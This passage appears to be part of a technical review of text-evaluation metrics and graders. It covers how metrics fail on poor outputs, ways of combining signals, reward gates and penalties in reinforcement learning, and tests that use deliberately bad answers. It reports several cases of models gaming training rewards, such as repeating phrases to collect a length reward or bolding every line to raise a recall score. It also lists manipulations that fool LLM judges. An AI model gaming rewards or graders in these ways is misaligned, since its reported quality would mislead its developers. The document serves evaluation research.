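YiSi-2 scores a translation by comparing it with the source text. For German, it correctly gave one very poor system a low score, which was enough to make its correlation with human ratings look excellent, even though its scores for the remaining systems had no relation to those ratings. For Russian, it gave a poor system a very high score, and the correlation became strongly negative. This serious fault was exposed only because that system happened to enter the contest. The correlations were calculated across whole systems, with only 11 to 22 per language pair, so one system can affect the result far more than one answer would in a set of a thousand.

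Gehrmann and colleagues report a related problem in summarization. Developers often tune and test metrics on the output of older systems, which can't represent what later systems will produce. Metrics that had correlated well with human ratings disagreed with one another on high-quality summaries, and later work found that they disagreed whenever the summaries were close in quality, whether good or bad.

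More recent tests confirm that metrics can do well on good translations and badly on very poor ones. Knowles, Larkin and Lo (2025), in *MSLC25*, note that the main annual contest normally tests new metrics only on high-quality systems. They added six Japanese-to-Chinese systems from different stages of training, the earliest of which produced nonsensical, repetitive text. The metric UvA-MT rated the earliest system about as highly as the best entries in the contest. MetricX-25 and a version of COMET that uses no reference translation had some trouble ranking the worst systems.

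UvA-MT scores a translation by the average likelihood of its tokens. Repetition can raise this kind of average, which may explain the result, but Knowles and colleagues didn't test this explanation. They covered only one language pair and ranked their six systems using BLEU and a brief manual check, though they say the worst output is visibly nonsense even to someone who can't read Chinese. They ask developers who can't test a metric on poor translations to say so when they release it.

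In *Contextual Metric Meta-Evaluation by Measuring Local Metric Accuracy*, Deviyani and Diaz (2025) propose testing metrics separately on different kinds of output. They damage each output, for example by dropping or swapping words, and count how often a metric scores the original above the damaged copy. Translation metrics were least accurate on translations that were already poor, and became more accurate as translation quality rose.

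Averaging a metric's accuracy over all kinds of output hides how much it varies between them. In a made-up example, one metric is right 90%, 90% and 30% of the time on three kinds of output, and another is right 70% of the time on each. Both average 70%, but a developer who has to grade the third kind should avoid the first metric.

Averaging over kinds of damage can also hide a fault. ROUGE-1 ignores word order, so it gives a text with swapped words the same score as the original and always fails that test. Deviyani and Diaz therefore apply four randomly chosen kinds of damage to each text, so that no single kind distorts the comparison between metrics. This is sensible for their purpose, but it would make it harder to see that ROUGE-1 ignores word order, which helps Answer B.

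The failures also occur with real translations. *When Metrics Reward the Worst Translations* (2026) examined translations of social media posts, many of which had errors involving cultural references. XCOMET, a newer version of COMET, gave error-free translations an average score of 0.568 and those with severe errors an average of 0.743. In 29.36% of the validation samples, it gave a high score to a translation that people had rated poor.

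Agreement with people about whole systems is even weaker evidence that a grader can mark individual answers. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) cites results from Mehri and Eskenazi, whose USR metric scored copied conversations above human replies. In those results, metrics that ranked conversational systems exactly as people did had agreement of only 0.12 to 0.61 on individual judgments. Errors on individual replies can cancel out in a system's average, but not when a student is graded on a single answer.

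### What aggregates are good for

Someone choosing one system from twenty needs a ranking, and separate signals often don't provide one. If system A scores higher than system B on readability but lower on F1, neither ranks higher without a rule for combining the two scores. Adding more signals makes disagreement more likely. If two systems were equally good and five unrelated signals each favoured one of them at random, all five would agree only about 6% of the time.

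An aggregate can also limit selective reporting. *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation* (2024) found 283 different metrics in a single year of papers, and fewer than 13% of their uses had a stated reason beyond following earlier work. If a researcher tries ten independent metrics on a new system that is no better than the old one, there is a 40% chance that at least one shows a difference significant at the 5% level. The chance is lower if the metrics respond to the same words. A researcher who commits to one aggregate in advance can't pick the most flattering result.

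That protection depends on fixing the weights before seeing the scores. In the three-signal example, B wins if readability has 15% of the weight and A wins if it has 17%, and a researcher could probably defend either figure. *Rigor in AI* (2025) recommends that researchers preregister what they will report and break down their results instead of giving only totals. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks them to explain their weights and how the total relates to results for subgroups, but neither paper requires them to give up the aggregate.

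Gehrmann and colleagues distinguish selecting the best model from finding out how good it is, and argue that current evaluation methods concentrate on selection. A single number is better suited to selecting a model than to finding out how good it is, but it can still lead to the wrong choice. A developer comparing the two versions of the model by mean score would pick the one with five keyword lists (0.7095) over the one with none (0.70).

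## Scoring with several signals, and testing the result

The developer in that example would have kept the better model if the grader had also required complete sentences, no matter how many words matched. Such a grader computes several signals for each answer, and its designer decides beforehand how a bad value on any one of them affects the grade.

### From answer to grade

A pipeline for the bread question could run in this order, with the cheapest steps first:

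1. Count the words that the answer shares with the reference, and compute both recall and precision. Low recall points to missing content, and low precision to surplus text.
2. Divide the answer's length by the reference's length. A high ratio suggests padding.
3. Compute the share of *n*-grams that are repeats, to catch loops and copied sentences.
4. Check word order or readability, for example with a parser that looks for complete sentences, to catch keyword lists.
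5. Split the answer into claims, merge duplicates, as CORE does, and count the rest. This targets reworded repetition and text that asserts nothing.
6. Have an LLM judge rate relevance, to catch text that is true but off the subject.
7. Have the judge compare the claims with the reference, to catch fluent falsehoods.
8. Combine the signals, and store the separate values along with the grade.

If an answer fails an early check badly enough, the pipeline can skip the later steps, which cost more.

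For step 3, *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) defines the repetition rate as

$$\text{rep}_n = 1 - \frac{\text{distinct } n\text{-grams}}{\text{all } n\text{-grams}}$$

Answer C, "yeast ferments sugar" written four times, has eleven bigrams, of which three are distinct, so its repetition rate is 1 − 3/11 = 8/11, or 0.73. Two copies of the phrase would give 0.40, and forty would give 0.97. In the 2019 paper, a conventionally trained model had a rate of 0.523 for runs of four tokens when it searched for highly probable text. With training that discouraged repetition, the rate was 0.019. The measure also detects repetition where likelihood scores fail. When He and colleagues appended thirty copies of a phrase to Wikipedia paragraphs, perplexity improved, but the four-token repetition rate rose from 0.7% to 37.8%.

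The next table applies the signals to the four bread answers. It assumes that D, the stuffed, padded and false answer, consists of ordinary sentences without repeats.

| Signal, and when it raises a flag | A (honest) | B (keyword list) | C (repetitive) | D (stuffed, padded, false) | Flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, below 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 1.00 | C |
| Precision, below 0.30 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 | C, D |
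| Length ratio, above 2 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 4.0 | D |
| Repeated bigrams, above 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.73 | near 0 | C |
| Distinct claims, below 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | several | B, C |
| Readability, no sentences | sentence | list | short sentences | sentences | B |
| Relevance, off the subject | relevant | same topic | relevant | partly relevant | perhaps D |
| Correctness, false or nothing asserted | correct | nothing asserted | true but incomplete | false | B, D |

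No single signal flags all three bad answers. B passes every signal based on counting words, and only the signals that check for sentences or statements flag it. Those signals usually need a language model, which can make mistakes, such as crediting a mention of the topic as a claim. Relevance adds little here because all four answers are about bread, but it would matter for an answer that was only a true, well-written paragraph on the history of baking.

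A developer has to choose the cut-offs on one set of answers and check them on another, because anyone can find cut-offs that separate four known answers.

### Ways to combine the signals

This example uses three of these signals. Answer A scores 0.60 for recall, 0.43 for precision and 1.00 for readability, and answer B scores 0.80, 1.00 and 0. The last column of the next table gives the readability score at which B would tie with A, in case the readability check scores lists too high.

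| Rule | Answer A | Answer B | Readability at which B catches up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted mean, readability 20% | 0.61 | 0.72 | already ahead |
| Weighted mean, equal weights | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| Geometric mean | 0.64 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Minimum | 0.43 | 0 | 0.43 |
| Gate: readability of at least 0.50, then F1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50, where it overtakes A |
| Profile with no total | 0.60, 0.43, 1.00 | 0.80, 1.00, 0 | no ranking |

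In a weighted mean, a high signal can offset a low one, so the ranking depends on the weights. The geometric mean multiplies the signals before taking a root, so one zero makes the whole score zero. This is harsh if the zero is a measurement error, because a sound answer scores zero overall when the parser fails on it and returns 0.

The minimum grades an answer by its lowest signal alone. A gets 0.43 because its precision is low, and an answer with 0.43 on all three signals would get the same grade. A gate is a threshold that an answer must meet on one signal before its other signals count. F1 still ranks the answers that pass, but if the threshold is 0.50, an answer at 0.49 loses all the credit it would have kept at 0.50.

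Gates work best on signals that sound answers almost always pass. A gate requiring precision of at least 0.50 would reject A, which is written in the writer's own words, and let B through. A readability gate is better because an honest writer has little reason to answer a request for an explanation with a list of nouns and verbs.

A teacher can see from a profile that B has perfect precision but no readable sentence. However, the profile doesn't rank the answers, and someone has to read it. A practical compromise is to use one score to rank the answers that pass the gates, and keep the profile beside that score.

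### Gates and penalties in training rewards

Developers have tried most of these rules in reinforcement learning, where a flaw in how the signals are combined soon affects what the model writes. The simplest rule is a weighted sum, in which a large enough reward can outweigh a penalty. *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (2025) combines a reward for correct answers to multiple-choice questions with two penalties, one for revealing the answer too early and one for faulty structure.

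*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of failed training runs, describes a search agent with a five-part reward. The model exploited the version that added the parts together, and the fix was to give credit for good behaviour only when the answer was correct. This gate gives almost no guidance to a model that gets nearly every answer wrong, because the other parts then rarely count.

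Multiplying is a softer alternative to gating. Lian and colleagues dealt with long lists of emotion words by multiplying the accuracy reward by a factor that falls as the number of words rises relative to the reference. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) compares multiplication with gates. If correctness is always 0 or 1, multiplying it by a length factor applies that factor only to correct answers. If correctness can take values in between, multiplication weakens the effect of length gradually as correctness falls, while a gate switches it on at a threshold. In the paper's experiments, multiplication shortened responses and matched the task reward of ordinary training. The gated versions, which added a length penalty above various thresholds, scored worse and produced responses that were too short.

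Rangapur, Jimeno Yepes and colleagues (2026), in *OCRia-1 Technical Report*, use both sums and gates. Their model transcribes images of document pages, and its reward has 34 components, 12 of which are penalties. A gate multiplies the seven main content scores, including those for tables. If *n* is the length of the output in characters and *n\** that of the reference, the part of the gate that deals with excess length is

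$$g = \min\!\left(1,\ \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{4-r}{2.5}\right)\right), \qquad r = \frac{1.5\,n}{1.5\,n^* + 250}$$

Here *r* is roughly the output's length divided by the reference's.

For a reference of 2,000 characters, an output keeps full credit up to 3,250 characters, 86% at 4,000, and none from about 8,670. A separate penalty starts at 2,600 characters and lowers the total directly. The gate also multiplies content credit by the share of the output that is not runaway repetition, so an output that is half runaway repetition keeps at most half its content credit.

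The extra 250 characters protect short pages from losing credit over a trivial difference. They also make the formula too lenient for the bread question, where the reference has only 69 characters. An answer could have 353 before losing credit, and the forty words of Answer D would probably fit within that.

The gate takes away up to 70% of the content credit for outputs that are too short. Rangapur and colleagues don't also subtract a penalty for shortness, because that could give an empty output a higher reward than one with half the page. If their penalty for unfinished tables had applied to every table without a proper ending, an output would have lost less reward by leaving a table out than by cutting it short. The penalty therefore applies only if the output also has far fewer rows than the reference or leaves the table unbalanced on a page that has one.

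The finished model scored highest on all four benchmarks in the report. Rangapur and colleagues attribute this mainly to their training data, so the scores are weak evidence that the gates helped.

### Two studies with human ratings

*Combining Multiple Metrics for Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Conversations* (Choi, Collins and colleagues, 2024) merges six metrics into one score for chatbot replies. Five already existed, including BLEU, ROUGE-L and BERTScore. The sixth, new in this paper, counts words that a reply shares with a source document. It gives less credit for words already used often in the conversation, and subtracts 0.005 for each character to represent reading time.

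They compared the best single metric with two kinds of combination trained on human ratings. One kind used the same weights for every reply, and the other used a small network, called a mixture of experts, to choose the weights for each reply. The table gives the rank correlation with people's overall ratings on two collections of conversations.

| Method | Topical Chat | Persona Chat |
|---|---|---|
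| Best single metric (their own) | 0.415 | 0.481 |
| Best combination with fixed weights | 0.432 | 0.529 |
| Weights chosen for each reply | 0.514 | 0.531 |

Combining metrics helped on both datasets, but varying the weights made a clear difference only on Topical Chat. Each test used just 50 replies, though Choi and colleagues averaged the results over 15 random splits.

When Choi and colleagues removed the repetition discount from their metric, its correlation fell by only 0.004 on Topical Chat and 0.020 on Persona Chat, probably because few of the rated replies were very repetitive. The same problem affects any weights learned from ordinary answers. If none of the rated answers contain loops, the ratings provide no basis for giving a loop detector much weight, however reliable it is. Choi and colleagues proposed their combined score as a possible training reward but left that test for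 later.

*Transparent Reference-free Automated Evaluation of Open-Ended User Survey Responses* (An, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes a grader for written answers to market research surveys, which have no reference answers. The grader first filters out gibberish such as "asdf". For English, this filter checks how common the pairs of neighbouring letters are, whether there are unusually long runs of vowels or consonants, and what share of the words are in a dictionary. The filter classified 98% of 100 test responses correctly, compared with 53% when it checked only letter pairs.

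GPT-4o-mini then rates effort from 0 to 7, and relevance and completeness from 0 to 4, and gives a short reason for each rating. An and colleagues compared these ratings with human ones on 94 English and 100 Korean responses. The table gives the rank correlations, with those for the best simpler method in brackets.

| Rating | English | Korean |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | 0.82 (0.79, length) | 0.80 (0.76, length) |
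| Relevance | 0.86 (0.58, sentence similarity) | 0.60 (0.55, sentence similarity) |
| Completeness | 0.82 (0.67, length) | 0.75 (0.66, length) |

To predict an expert's rating of overall quality, they tried adding the three ratings, weighting them by regression, and asking a language model to merge them. Adding them worked about as well as regression, with correlations of 0.90 for both in English and 0.60 and 0.61 in Korean. The language model did slightly worse, at 0.87 in English and 0.54 in Korean. A randomly chosen response that the expert would accept had a higher sum than a randomly chosen unacceptable one 97% of the time in English and 83% in Korean. The expert read the Korean responses in translation, which may account for some of the difference.

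These are good results for ordinary survey responses, whose writers may be careless but have little reason to study the grader. Answer B would pass the gibberish filter because every word in it is in the dictionary. The effort rating is also a weak defence against padding, since the language model's effort ratings agreed with people's ratings only slightly better than a word count did. Adding the three ratings together means that a high effort rating can make up for a low completeness rating.

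### What the extra signals cost

Each added check can reject good answers as well as bad ones. Suppose a pipeline has five flags, each wrongly raised on 2% of good answers, and the errors are independent. The share of good answers with at least one false flag is

$$1 - 0.98^5 = 0.096$$

or 9.6%. With eight flags it would be 14.9%. If the flags tend to make mistakes on the same answers, the total is lower, but it can't fall below 2%. To keep the total at 2% with five independent flags, each could be wrong on only about 0.4% of good answers.

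False flags matter most when bad answers are rare. If 10 of 1,000 answers are degenerate and the five flags catch all of them, they also flag about 95 of the 990 good ones, so fewer than one in ten flagged answers is bad. Sending flagged answers to a person is therefore much safer than setting their grades to zero.

Requiring two flags instead of one would cut false alarms from 9.6% to about 0.4%. It would still catch B, C and D, because each raises at least three flags in the table. But it would miss an answer with a single severe fault, such as one that is fluent, relevant and concise but false, so a correctness flag probably needs to be enough on its own.

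Repetition flags cause particular trouble because some good text repeats itself. Consider this answer to a question about three capitals:

> the capital of France is Paris the capital of Spain is Madrid the capital of Italy is Rome

It has 17 bigrams, 13 of them distinct, so its repetition rate is 4/17 = 0.24. The cut-off of 0.20 in the table would flag it, though no statement is repeated. Technical explanations have to repeat their terms, and code repeats whole lines.

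One solution is to allow as much repetition as the reference contains. *Neural Text Generation with Artificial Negative Examples* (2020) uses a measure called REP that counts, for each repeated *n*-gram *s*, only the surplus over the reference:

$$\text{surplus}(s) = \max\{0,\ \text{count in answer} - \text{count in reference}\}$$

If the reference lists the capitals in the same way, the surplus is zero. Answer C has a surplus of three for "yeast ferments" and three for "ferments sugar". This comparison works only if the reference has a similar format. If the reference were a table, the repeated wording in the list of capitals would count as surplus.

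*VAGEN* (2025), which trained agents to act on images over several turns, instead made the penalty depend on correctness. It subtracted 0.1 only if a response was repetitive and had an F1 below 0.7 against the correct description of the situation. An agent whose surroundings haven't changed can therefore repeat a correct description without penalty. The survey grader by An and colleagues has exceptions for laughter such as "haha" and stretched words such as "soooo".

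### When a model trains against the new signals

A signal that works as a check can stop working once it becomes part of a training reward. *Gazal-R1* (2025) used a length-based reward in training a medical reasoning model, and the model began repeating phrases to get it. The developers then penalized responses with too many repeated three-word sequences. A model can avoid that penalty by rewording the same point, as the models tuned to inflate factual precision did.

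Rangapur and colleagues ran into two problems of this kind. The tests of text formatting measured only recall, so a model could score higher by putting every line in bold or italics. They added a penalty for formatting that the page doesn't have. In one training run, they also rescaled the reward components to vary by the same amount, which gave the penalties as much influence as the scores they were supposed to protect. The model stopped producing any formatting, so its formatting score collapsed and its overall score fell.

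A component's influence can also change during training while its weight stays fixed. Their training method compares several outputs for the same page, so a component has no effect on the ranking if all the outputs score the same on it, and a component with a small weight can dominate if its scores vary a lot. In another run, the formatting component became the largest influence on the ranking within ten steps, the table component lost half its influence, and the table scores got worse. Developers therefore have to monitor each signal during training, and preferably keep at least one good measurement out of the reward so that training doesn't directly optimize for it.

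### Testing with deliberately bad answers

A developer can find many of these faults before training by giving the grader answers whose correct grade is obvious. A script can generate most of these test answers from a set of questions, references and good answers.

| Test answer | How to make it | Condition for passing |
|---|---|---|
| Empty answer | Submit no text | Lowest possible score |
| Keyword list | Keep only the reference's content words | Below the pass mark |
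| Shuffled reference | Put all the reference's words in random order | Below the pass mark |
| Copied question | Submit the question as the answer | Below the pass mark |
| Repeated sentence | Add 1, 3, 10 and 30 copies of a sentence to a sound answer | Never above the original |
| Irrelevant padding | Add a true paragraph on another subject to a sound answer | Not above the original |
| Sound but unusual answer | Collect paraphrases, lists and code that people have approved | Above the pass mark |

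The shuffled reference quickly tests whether a grader ignores word order, since it gets perfect token recall, precision and F1. The repetition test needs several lengths because some likelihood scores penalize a few copies but not many copies. The test in the last row detects graders that are too strict.

Developers should write down the pass conditions before running the tests. Otherwise, someone who sees a keyword list score 0.45 may be tempted to set the limit at 0.50. The grader should also have to pass tests with fixed score limits, not only comparisons with the original answer, because a grader that gives every answer 0.50 never scores a padded answer above the original.

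Rangapur and colleagues tested every component of their reward on constructed answers and drew three rules from the results. A component that finds nothing to compare must return zero, because a fixed middle score had given an empty answer a quarter of the total. A check on order must require some content, since an empty answer has nothing out of order. A check on counts or labels must also require correct placement, because otherwise an answer with all the right elements in the wrong places can still score well.

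The number of test answers determines how rare a failure the test can detect. If a grader wrongly accepts a fraction *p* of keyword lists, the chance of seeing at least one such failure among *n* lists is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs in 1% of them,

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} = 298.1$$

so the developer needs 299 lists. For a failure in 0.1% of lists, it takes 2,995. A clean result on 40 lists is still compatible, at the same level of confidence, with a failure rate of about 7%.

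The calculation assumes independent answers, but 299 shuffled versions of one reference would mostly test the same thing. It also applies to each kind of bad answer separately, so a developer who wants the same assurance for six kinds needs about 1,800 answers. Even then, with a failure rate of just under 1%, someone who can submit 100 different lists and keep the best would succeed about 63% of the time, and a model in training makes far more attempts than that.

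### The *Scoring Rules!* tests

In August 2026, Xu, Lu and colleagues published a set of such tests with stated pass conditions in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*. They used seven datasets covering peer reviews, summaries and answers to questions. Some tests degraded a text, for instance by deleting every other sentence or replacing the text with one on a different topic, and a metric passed if its average score fell significantly. Other tests manipulated a text without adding information, and a metric passed if its average score did not rise significantly.

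They tested four LLM judges that compared each answer with a reference, and three metrics based on mutual information, which measures how much one text reveals about another. GEM measures how much reading the answer raises the probability that a language model assigns to the reference. The other two metrics use a language model to compare the answer with its own reference and with references for unrelated tasks. One of them, TVD-MI, compares whole texts, and the other, a new version of TVD-MI, compares the answer with single statements from the references.

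| Metric | Degradation tests failed, of 37 | Manipulation tests failed, of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 18 |
| Judge: GPT-5-mini | 5 | 19 |
| Judge: Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 | 20 |
| Judge: GPT-4o-mini | 10 | 26 |
| GEM | 5 | 7 |
| TVD-MI, whole texts | 15 | 0 |
| New version, single statements | 3 | 0 |

On ordinary texts, the judges agreed with people more closely than the other metrics did. GPT-5-mini's correlations with human ratings ranged from 0.26 to 0.63 across four datasets, compared with 0.20 to 0.47 for the statement-based metric. A developer who chose a metric by these correlations would have picked a judge that failed most of the manipulation tests.

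TVD-MI's perfect record on manipulation is less impressive given its 15 failures on degradation, since a metric that hardly reacts to anything will rarely react to manipulation. Low sensitivity doesn't explain the result for the statement-based version, which detected most of the damage. The choice of model doesn't explain it either, because Claude Haiku 4.5, which did the comparisons inside that metric, failed 20 tests when it graded directly.

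Most of the judges' failures had little to do with padding. Sorting the published results by type of manipulation gives these totals for the four judges:

| Manipulation | Tests failed |
|---|---|
| Adding fixed filler sentences | 7 of 28 |
| Rephrasing | 22 of 28 |
| Hedging the claims | 20 of 20 |
| Exaggerating the claims | 19 of 20 |
| Making the text more negative | 7 of 12 |
| Making the text more favourable | 8 of 12 |

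All seven failures on filler came from peer reviews. No judge gave padded summaries or padded answers to questions a significantly higher average score. Hedging and exaggeration both raised scores almost every time, even though they are opposites. A language model rewrote the text in both cases, and judges may have preferred its prose, as the result for plain rephrasing also suggests. Some of that preference could be legitimate if the rewritten text was easier to read, but Xu and colleagues count any gain in score without new information as a failure.

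They also ran the tests on ROUGE-L, BLEU and BERTScore, and for these they report the size of each change but not the number of failures. Filler had no consistent effect on the two overlap metrics, ROUGE-L and BLEU. It raised them by 0.48 and 0.41 standard deviations respectively on one set of peer reviews, but lowered BLEU on other datasets.

The manipulations did not include keyword lists, copied questions or repeated sentences, but the formula for the statement-based metric gives some idea of how it would treat them. It simplifies to

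$$\text{score} = \text{share of own reference supported} - \text{share of unrelated references supported}$$

Suppose the bread reference contains three statements, and none of the four answers supports anything in the unrelated references. Answer A scores 1.00. Answer C supports one of the three statements and scores 0.33, whether it repeats its phrase forty times or uses it once. Adding a paragraph on the history of baking to Answer A would not change its score, because the score is a form of recall. Answer B also scores 1.00 if the language model accepts a list of words as support for a statement.
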